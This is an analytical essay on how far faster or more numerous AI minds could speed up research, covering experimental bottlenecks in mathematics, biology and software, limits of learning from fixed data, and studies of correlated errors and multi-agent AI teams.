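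In October OpenAI released results on 372 families of problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and used three hours' worth of computing on average for each solution it found. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If the failures took as long as the successes, the whole effort came to 12,000 hours, or 16 months for one agent working without a break. Because no attempt had to wait for a laboratory, 4,000 agents working at once could do the same work in an afternoon.

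Codebreaking can be just as free of waiting when it consists of mathematics. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model took 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Two years is nearly 300 times as long, but that ratio overstates the model's speed because the reviewers had other work and needed sleep. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which they could do because nobody had deployed it yet. Replacing a scheme already built into millions of devices would have taken far longer.

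### When a proof counts as finished

Some waiting remains even in mathematics, because somebody has to check the result. Two of OpenAI's mathematicians thought about the unit distance proof for a day before they began to believe it, and nine mathematicians outside the company later verified it. Roberts notes in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that a few of the October papers needed corrections or had to be withdrawn.

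Software can shorten this stage. Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was 17 million lines long, yet two independent groups confirmed it within a day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Translating an ordinary proof into Lean takes a lot of work, but machines can do that too. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that in August Claude produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in about eleven days. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem.

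Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude worked out. Mathematicians expect to spend months studying the proof. So the thinking share of mathematics is close to 100% if the goal is only to find out whether the hypothesis is true, but if the goal is for people to know why it is true, they also need time to learn at human speed.

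### Proteins that have to be made

Software alone can't show whether a newly designed protein works, so researchers have to make the protein and test it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how general-purpose language models reasoned and wrote code to design new proteins, each meant to bind to a chosen target molecule. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

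A success rate of one in nine adds little time when designs can be tested together. If each design had an independent 11% chance of success, a batch of 26 would contain at least one success 95% of the time. A laboratory can test all 26 together in about the time it takes to test one. If better thinking doubled the success rate, a batch of 13 would be enough. That would save materials, but the round of tests would take just as long.

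Thinking faster saves little time once the designs are ready. It helps more if the first batch fails and someone must work out why before ordering the next. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine. A protein that attaches to the right molecule may still break down in the blood or harm the liver, and the tests for these problems come one after another, each with a longer wait than the last.

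### Delays further down the line

Software should be a favourable case for speed, since both the work and most of the tests run on computers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) that downloads did not rise to match.

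Amdahl's law lets us roughly interpret these figures. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came 1.3 times as fast, then writing code was only about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would be tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it with customers. Even instant coding would then make releases only 1.6 times as frequent. The estimate is crude, because 180% is the top of a range and extra activity is not quite the same as extra speed. Much of the remaining work is thinking, which people still did at their usual pace. A mind that could do all the thinking faster would gain more than a tool that only speeds up coding.

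The queue is more visible with security flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total had been fixed. Some of the reports were no doubt recent, and the proportion should rise as maintainers catch up. But if maintainers can handle only so many a month, finding flaws faster makes the queue longer. An AI could also write the repairs, but maintainers would then have a queue of repairs to review.

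These limits on capacity differ from fixed delays. If every repair took a month but maintainers could work on any number at once, a tenfold rise in reports would produce a tenfold rise in repairs one month later. Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes from start to finish. It doesn't cover how many projects can run at once, so a field with long delays can still produce many more results per year once the first ones arrive.

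### How fast could biology go?

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the best-known attempt to allow for these delays in biology. It predicts that powerful AI could make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100, a tenfold gain. If the whole gain came from minds a hundred times faster than people, thinking would have to account for about 91% of the time biological research now takes. If the minds were only ten times faster, thinking would have to account for all of it, with no time spent waiting for experiments.

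Amodei argues that experiments and human institutions may severely limit his millions of AI geniuses at first, but he expects them to find ways around the delays over time, so his argument doesn't rest on speed alone. Clinical trials are his hardest case. He thinks they are slow mainly because researchers must measure carefully to tell whether a drug with a small effect works. Trials of drugs with large effects can go much faster, as with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in about nine months.

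Statistics supports him up to a point. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, and doctors can recruit them sooner. But they must still wait for the disease to develop. Testing a drug meant to prevent dementia in people of 60 may take many years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. The vaccine trials were quick partly because so many people were catching the virus.

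Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the slower process in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. They point out that electric motors did little for factories until owners had redesigned their buildings and working practices around them, which took decades. They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes can kill. The makers of self-driving cars, for example, had to gather experience on real roads gradually because they couldn't risk many crashes.

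In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan apply similar reasoning to research. Like Chollet, they think the growing number of papers has brought no matching rise in progress, so they doubt that producing papers is the bottleneck. Using AI to write more of them could be like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

The figures on software releases and security flaws fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view well. The results in mathematics don't refute it, since proving a theorem doesn't require reorganising a factory or a hospital, but they do show how quickly discovery can move when there are few outside delays. Amodei is mostly concerned with discoveries and cures, while Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with when a technology changes ordinary life. Biologists could make discoveries ten times faster while hospitals adopted new treatments at the usual pace.

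How much patients would gain depends on whether the later stages are merely slow or also short of capacity. If a treatment takes five years to discover and ten to test and bring into use, making discovery ten times faster gets it to patients in ten and a half years rather than fifteen, only 1.4 times as fast. But if ten times as many treatments enter testing each year, ten times as many will eventually reach patients each year, provided there are enough volunteers, clinics and regulators to handle them. Treatments would then reach patients at Amodei's tenfold pace, starting about a decade after discovery sped up. If the number of trials can't grow, treatments won't reach patients at that pace, and the AI systems would do better to use their extra thought to choose which few treatments to test.

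## How far more thinking can replace more evidence

More thinking can't speed up an experiment, but it may get more out of the results. When observations are scarce, a population of fast or numerous minds would learn more than we do from the same data only if the data contain something we have missed.

### Ten years to study each picture

Yudkowsky thinks we miss almost everything we could learn from our evidence. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140, and one in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night some of the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star per second, always by a factor of exactly 256. These changes work like the ones and zeros of a message, which stops after about four million bits, or a month and a half. The bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. Scientists all over the world study it for ten years before a second grid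 arrives, and the third takes another ten years.

When the second grid arrives, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to a fixed rule. The second grid fits small movements of the objects. The third shows how those movements change over time, so physicists have to revise their equations. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. By then, people have worked out much of the physics of another universe from a few still pictures.

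The moral of Yudkowsky's story is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the evidence available to him. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's simpler theory more likely. He believes our own civilisation would think of it too if it had ten years for each frame, so his claim is partly about speed and numbers. The story doesn't separate the effects of intelligence, numbers and speed. Its humans are cleverer than we are, a whole planet of them works on the problem, and they live about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, with half a billion years passing on Earth during three of the aliens' days.

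Ten years of thought also did not decide between the two theories, but the first 128 bits of the second grid ruled out the cellular automaton in just over two minutes.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer. On average, one new bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Picking out one theory from a million equally likely ones therefore takes about 20 bits. A few seconds of video contain far more than that, but bits that repeat earlier ones or are unrelated to the question don't help.

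### What a falling apple leaves open

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal set out to show that the webcam passage is wrong, or at least misleading. The first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly, some markings disappear round one edge while new ones appear at the other, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple is accelerating. But new frames soon add less, and frame 21 adds hardly anything to the first 20.

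According to Newton, all objects attract one another, but nobody could see this in a video of two apples falling side by side. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, each would move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that because of an arithmetic error, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. The evidence that favours general relativity over Newton is fainter still. Mercury's orbit, for example, departs from Newton's predictions by about a hundredth of a degree per century.

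At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. Any mind that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been fooled.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be on the superintelligence's list of possibilities, while titotal takes him to mean that it would be near the top. Getting a theory onto the list is much easier than ranking it near the top, but a mind that wants to build something with the theory has to know whether it is right. If an AI had the results of the same experiments people had, titotal expects it would find the laws of physics far faster than they did.

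The history of Mercury partly supports Yudkowsky. Astronomers had known since 1859 that its orbit didn't match predictions, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy without any new observations of the planet. But *Limits to Learning*, an online essay which argues that data limit every kind of mind, points out that Einstein's culture had already given him Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. The first two were largely products of thought, but the experiment was new evidence gathered after 1859.

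### Two explanations for the same fall

Among the rival explanations that titotal lists is that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. If the ship accelerates at the right rate, the apple falls exactly as it would on Earth. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the camera is on a planet rather than in a ship:

*odds after the video = odds before × (chance of this video on a planet ÷ chance of this video in a ship)*

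Both explanations predict the same video, so the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. If the odds were even before the first frame, they are still even after the millionth. This is true whether the viewer is a person, a million people or a superintelligence.

More thinking can still change the odds assigned before seeing the video, for instance by showing that one explanation is simpler than it looked. It can also suggest a measurement that would distinguish a planet from a ship. A planet's pull weakens with height, so an object at the top of a 100-metre tower weighs about 31 millionths less than at the bottom. In a ship of the same height, the difference would be far too small to detect. If an instrument reports a difference 99% of the time on a planet and 1% of the time in a ship, a single positive reading changes the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favour of a planet.

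Choosing experiments well can save a lot of waiting. If 1,000 theories are equally likely and half of them predict that a test will come out positive, the result provides one bit of information. If only one theory predicts a positive result, the test provides about 0.011 bits on average, so the first test provides nearly 90 times as much information. Fast minds with slow instruments could therefore gain a great deal by thinking about what to measure next, even after they have learned all they can from past results.

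### Reading the same text again

*Limits to Learning* gives readers a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. The papers sound more useful, but they would contain fifty years of other people's thinking as well as their data. Experiments with language models separate thinking from data better, because researchers can keep the data fixed and increase only the computation.

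In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. They then tested the models on other text from the same source. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

Larger models and repeated passes through the text helped at first, then did harm because the models overfitted, learning accidental features of their training text that don't occur elsewhere. Ordinary methods got the loss down to 3.75. Penalising large values inside the model up to 30 times more heavily than usual prevented the overfitting, and the loss then fell steadily with model size towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further.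 Three models of 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With infinitely many models, each infinitely large, the estimated limit was 3.17. A loss of 3.75 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 43 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.17 to choosing among 24.

Ordinary methods would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That multiple is an extrapolation, but the best group of models the researchers actually trained, five with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as ordinary methods would with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers also trained one small model on the output of eight, which kept 83% of the benefit without the need to run all eight for every prediction.

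A further experiment produced a much larger figure. Eight copies of an existing model, trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, scored better together than one copy trained on all 73 billion. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold gain, but extra computation explains only part of it. With default settings, the average score after 4 billion tokens was 30.6%. Processing the text in smaller batches raised it to 34.5%, adding repeated passes raised it to 35.8%, and using eight models raised it to 40.6%. The model trained on all the text scored 39.2% with default settings, and better settings might have raised its score too.

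Later work shows the gains levelling off. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained models on 100 million tokens. Eight separate models, making 256 passes through the text in total, did as well as a simple baseline would with about ten times as much text. With the same number of passes, a new method in which most models also learned from their predecessors matched the baseline with 12 times the text. Increasing the passes to 960 nearly quadrupled the computation but raised that multiple only to 12.9, a smaller gain than the new method had brought. These multiples aren't comparable with the Stanford group's, which used a different baseline.

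Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain why averaging has a limit. In their simplified model of learning, the expected error of *E* models trained on the same data is

*shared error + (error of one model − shared error) ÷ E*

Averaging models removes the mistakes unique to each one, but not the mistakes they share because they learned from the same data. If one model's error is 1.0 and 0.6 of that is shared, averaging ten models reduces the error to 0.64, and averaging a million reduces it to almost exactly 0.6. Reducing it further requires more data or a better way of learning from the data.

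The benefit a single model gets from rereading is also limited. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) estimated how much fresh text repeated text is worth. Their formula implies that, with 20 tokens of text per parameter, endless rereading is worth at most about 19 times the original text for a model with 14 million parameters, but only about four times for one with 600 million. This limit also falls as the amount of text per parameter grows, whereas the Stanford group expects its gains to persist with larger amounts of text. However, much of the Stanford gain came from averaging several models, which Qin and colleagues did not test. Both groups used models that are tiny by 2026 standards.

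Other ways of using more computation have produced smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained their models on copies of the text with random words blanked out, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the Stanford group had another model rephrase each document. The benefit levelled off at the equivalent of about 1.48 times as much text after 32 versions, but reached 1.80 times when the other model inserted explanations into the documents instead. But that model had learned from far more text, so it may have supplied some outside evidence.

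Making repeated passes over scarce data is roughly what a fast mind could do, and training separate models on it is roughly what a large population could do. Both methods helped, but in most of these experiments the gain was equivalent to having a few times more data, and returns were diminishing. A scientist might gain more than these models did, because she can reason about what she reads and decide what to look at next, whereas the models only learned to predict text chosen for them.

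### What a simulation can leave out

Minds that run short of observations might make their own by simulating what they want to study. Kelly replies that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. A simpler model can run faster, but checking it still means waiting for results from real bodies. Kelly grants that simulations help researchers pick out the most promising options.

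The detail a simulation leaves out often doesn't matter. An astronomer can predict eclipses while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except its size and motion, and a computer can calculate centuries of them in seconds. A simulation of Go leaves out nothing, and AlphaGo Zero learned the game without any outside evidence.

In other cases, nobody knows beforehand which details matter. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a professor who predicted how Poland's economy would change when the country gave up socialism. He considered only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and his predictions were fairly accurate. He expected unemployment to rise from less than 1% to perhaps 10% as the government closed unproductive plants, but it rose more slowly because the government closed fewer than it had said it would. Afterwards,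 he could add the government's caution to his model. A million copies of him might have simulated a cautious government in advance, along with many other possibilities, but they would still have had to guess how likely the government was to be cautious.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Sotala is mainly concerned with the argument that the world's unpredictability limits intelligence. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that small uncertainties grow as a forecast extends further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. For instance, if errors double every two days, they grow about a thousandfold in 20 days. Extending a forecast by 20 days with the same accuracy would require starting measurements about a thousand times more precise.

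Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them. His evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers forecast political and economic events. The best volunteers, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They also did better than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports, even though the superforecasters had less evidence.

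Part of the superforecasters' method was slow, careful work. One had to judge whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. He read up on whether scientists could still detect it years after a death, then listed and investigated its possible sources, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by Palestinian enemies and contamination after burial. A fast mind could do this for every question it faced, and a group could divide up the possibilities. In the tournament's first year, teams beat comparably trained individuals by 0.05 to 0.10 points on a scale where lower scores are better. That is a large effect compared with the gap between the superforecasters' average score of 0.25 and the other volunteers' 0.37.

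The record is much worse over longer periods. In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. More thought might not help there, because the outcome can depend on accidents that nobody could have observed in time. The tournament therefore doesn't establish Sotala's conclusion that limits on prediction hardly restrict what AI could achieve. He has a better argument, which is that a mind can still react to events it can't foresee. Expert players don't plan a whole game before the first move, and a fast mind could revise its plans many times while its opponents were still considering theirs.

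### Practising without the world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that AI systems could become good at most things by improving one another inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He expects AI systems doing research in isolation to raise their successors' scores on the tests they have without much improving the abilities those tests are meant to measure. For example, he mentions that human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that an automatic grader had accepted.

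Reed thinks the problem is a lack of practice. Text about most jobs describes the work but doesn't record the steps, so training on it is like teaching a program chess from commentary without any games. Software is an exception because the code is the work. He argues that better sample efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data. AIs can't simulate the missing data either, because they have no way to check the simulation. In a market, some of the facts don't exist yet, since nobody knows what customers will choose until they have something to choose from.

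The best reply is in Sotala's study, written ten years earlier. Skill requires feedback, but the feedback doesn't have to come from one's own actions. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They guess a grandmaster's next move, then check whether they were right. An AI could do the same with the vast number of conversations, videos and research papers online, predicting what people did next and checking the record.

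This works only where a record exists and shows what happened, and even then it can't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If a company cut its prices and its sales rose, the record alone may not show whether the price cut or a rival's bankruptcy was responsible. A mind might study that record for a thousand years and still be unable to tell, but it could find out if it were able to change prices in some shops and not in others.

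Reed may also underestimate how far skills transfer. The language models that directed a simulated humanoid had learned mostly from text and images, yet the best of them succeeded more than half the time after a few practice runs. However, they needed those runs, and they practised in a simulation that someone else had built.

Even if Reed is right, his argument limits isolated minds rather than fast or numerous ones. He doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and he expects progress to come from putting AI to work throughout the economy, where large numbers would be a great advantage. A person who negotiated one contract a week would need about 19,000 years to negotiate a million. A million copies of an AI, sharing what they learned, could do it in a week if they found enough people to negotiate with.

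## Whether many minds add up

A million negotiators can each work on a different contract, but research is harder to divide because separate teams can duplicate each other's discoveries. As the number of researchers grows, they also use up the easy problems, and those who think alike make the same mistakes.

### Doing the same work twice

Economists describe duplicated work with a parallelisation exponent, written λ (lambda). N researchers working at the same time make N^λ times as much progress as one. If λ is 1, no work overlaps and a thousand researchers make a thousand times as much progress. If λ is 0.75, they make about 178 times as much, and if it is 0.5, only about 32 times. The opening example counted a million copies of a scientist as 1,000, which implies that λ is 0.5.

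The exponent applies to the number of minds, not to their speed. A mind running a hundred times faster does a hundred times as much work, if it never has to wait for anything, because it remembers what it has already tried. Duplicated work can therefore increase the advantage of fast copies over human researchers. The scientist's million copies, each a hundred times faster than she is, do ten times as much thinking per year as ten million people. With λ at 0.5, the people count as only about 3,200. The copies count as 1,000 before adjusting for speed and 100,000 after, about 32 times as many as the people. This assumes that the copies duplicate one another's work no more than people do, but copies of a single scientist probably would duplicate more.

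A fixed exponent can't hold for very large numbers. With λ at 0.5, about 2.8 billion researchers could do in ten minutes what one researcher does in a year. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that wants to double the rate at which it makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the project, they can't do it in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell, who heads the economics team at the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore adds an outright bound to the usual model of research:

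*effective research = the smaller of (research effort available) and (research effort that current methods can use at once)*

He calls the second quantity parallelisation technology. It includes anything that helps people divide work, do the parts simultaneously and combine the results, such as a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to the factory at once. If current methods can keep only 10,000 researchers usefully busy on a problem, the other 990,000 in a population of a million add nothing until the methods improve.

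Trammell applies this to AI systems that do AI research. Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the research effort grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion comes later than forecast. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

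Trammell thinks a technological explosion is still probable, and he doesn't estimate where the bound lies. He believes the world has usually run short of researchers before it ran short of ways to employ them, so we may learn little about the bound from past growth. The bound limits the collective route much more than the speed route. Part of it comes from computations that must wait for earlier ones, and he notes that faster chips would shorten these computations.

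### Problems that get harder

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of several technologies with the research effort behind them. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but the research workforce behind each doubling has grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the productivity growth from each unit of effort has fallen 41-fold, so productivity now grows a little more than half as fast as it did then.

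Bloom and his co-authors found strong support for Chollet's claim that science consumes exponentially more resources. Whether their findings also support his claim that progress is linear depends on the scale used. The number of transistors on a chip rose from thousands to billions, which is roughly linear only if each doubling counts as one step. For the whole economy, even the doublings have slowed. The study also measures quantities such as yields and productivity, whereas Chollet's claim is about how significant discoveries are.

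The figures for chips also show how slowly this loss can build up. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over some 20 doublings, so each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before. Suppose another technology follows the same pattern, and AI copies suddenly multiply the research effort by a hundred and then stay at that level. The first doubling takes a week instead of two years, and each later one takes 15% longer than the last. It takes about 33 doublings for the time per doubling to return to two years. Those 33 take some 13 years in total, instead of the 66 they would take at two years each.

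Part of the decline Bloom and his co-authors found may be due to duplication rather than difficulty, because the number of researchers grew over the same period. If λ were 0.5, a 23-fold rise in effort would amount to less than a fivefold rise in non-overlapping effort, and each unit of that effort would have become about 8.5 times less productive, rather than 41 times. The distinction matters here because a fast mind can avoid much of the duplication. Fast minds and large populations both reach the hard problems sooner, but neither can avoid the difficulty.

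### Minds that make the same mistakes

Suppose N minds estimate the same quantity and someone averages their answers. As with the averaged language models, the errors that everyone makes remain. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two minds' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The variance of the average, which measures how far off it tends to be, is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times the variance of one mind's answer. With independent minds it would be 1/N times as large. The effective number is therefore

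N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 minds count as | 1,000 minds count as | A million minds count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A group of any size counts as at most 1/ρ independent minds. *Odds Law* explains that this is because solvers who share training, methods or blind spots will meet some situations that mislead nearly all of them, where adding voters doesn't help.

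Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of answers, from 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

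Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. Their main panel had five small models, each prompted in two ways. The average correlation between errors was 0.21, so the ten judges counted as about 3.5 independent ones. Three much stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right about 92% of the time, but their few errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4. Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones raised the count to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models, which suggests that a few accurate judges can do better than a larger, more independent group.

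Copies of a single model are even more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates. On most of its question sets, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for different models. At a correlation of 0.9, no number of copies is worth more than about 1.1 independent estimators.

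Small changes don't make copies much more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each copy a different strategy for competition mathematics, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, didn't help. Hossain and his co-authors found that two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of nearly 0.4, higher than the average between different models.

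Letting the copies talk to each other can reduce the number of minds they add up to. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had up to thirty copies of a model debate their answers. Judged by the variety of their final answers, thirty copies counted as about 1.2 minds on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematical word problems. Copies that reconsidered the word problems without debating counted as about six. Debate led more copies to correct a mistake than to make one, but reconsidering alone helped nearly as much. Of the remedies Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing model families raised the ceiling. Most of their models were small.

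All these figures concern pooled judgement, but a group can do more than vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so with a reliable way to check answers the group would have done far better than any member. Shared errors also matter less when a group divides up the work. A thousand copies of a translator might add only as much to a vote as ten independent voters, but they could do nearly a thousand times the work of one copy by each translating a different book, even if they all mistranslate the same idiom.

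### Kasparov against the World

The chess game that Yudkowsky cites as evidence against crowds took place in 1999, when more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played Garry Kasparov over the internet. They had a day to vote on each move, with advice from four young experts. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

The average voter would have lost much faster, so the group played far better than its typical member. But it relied heavily on a few strong analysts, especially Irina Krush, one of the four experts. The game gives little reason to think that the other 50,000 added much. Many of them would have overlooked the same good moves, and votes count equally whether or not the voter has studied the position.

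Computer chess gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that human speech was the bottleneck. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by using hundreds of special chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. Each move depends on the ones before it, but the analysis of a single move can be split into many lines of play, and the chips could pool their results without discussion. Fifty thousand copies of Kasparov, with a day for each move, could also divide up the analysis, though they would all share his blind spots.

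### What happened when AI agents worked in teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim and colleagues, compared single AI agents with four kinds of team on six types of task. The table gives the worst and best team's results relative to a single agent with the same total computation.

| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on websites | −35% | +9% |
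| Routine office work | −11% | +6% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The planning task shows how a team can do worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the ingredients into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, which everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain.

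Experiments in 2026 often gave each added agent its own computing power, which is closer to the case of the scientist's copies. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild five large programs from scratch in six hours, without the internet. One agent's programs passed 19.3% of the tests on average, compared with 20.7% for eight agents, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. On one program, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Each doubling of the team raised its score by an average of about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 after that.

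Larger teams also got results sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour. Eight agents needed an hour and a half, and a single agent had not reached 30% after two hours. Some agents in the larger teams came to specialise in reviewing or combining the others' work, although nobody had assigned roles.

Other experiments found larger gains, though not on every task. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that going from one agent to 16 raised scores from 38% to 65% on searching for information and from 24% to 56% on formal mathematical proofs. On software repair, the gains stopped at about eight agents. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that having four agents work in parallel helped on three of four problems, but not on improving the training of a small language model. That last test is close to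 the experiment Trammell proposes for measuring how well AI research can be divided among agents, although he proposes using far more of them.

Training models to work together makes a difference. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to act as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists that shared one reward. The company scored 39.0% on olympiad-level proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent, and it did better on 12 of 16 tests overall, though not on coding. When they put two other models into the same arrangement without the training, each did worse on 12 of the 16 tests.

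They also compared using many agents with giving one agent more time to think. When a single agent was allowed to write as much text as the whole company, it recovered about four-fifths of the company's advantage but took about three times as long. A mind three times faster would have removed most of that delay. So in this experiment, greater speed could have replaced most of the gain from numbers, as *Superintelligence 5* argues it should.

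Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found a machine-learning task on which adding a second agent helped more than doubling the working time. Giving one agent twelve hours instead of six raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for six hours scored about five points more than one. Today's agents tend to get stuck in their first approach, and running them faster would only get them stuck sooner. The scientist's copies might get stuck less, since a person can leave a problem and come back to it.

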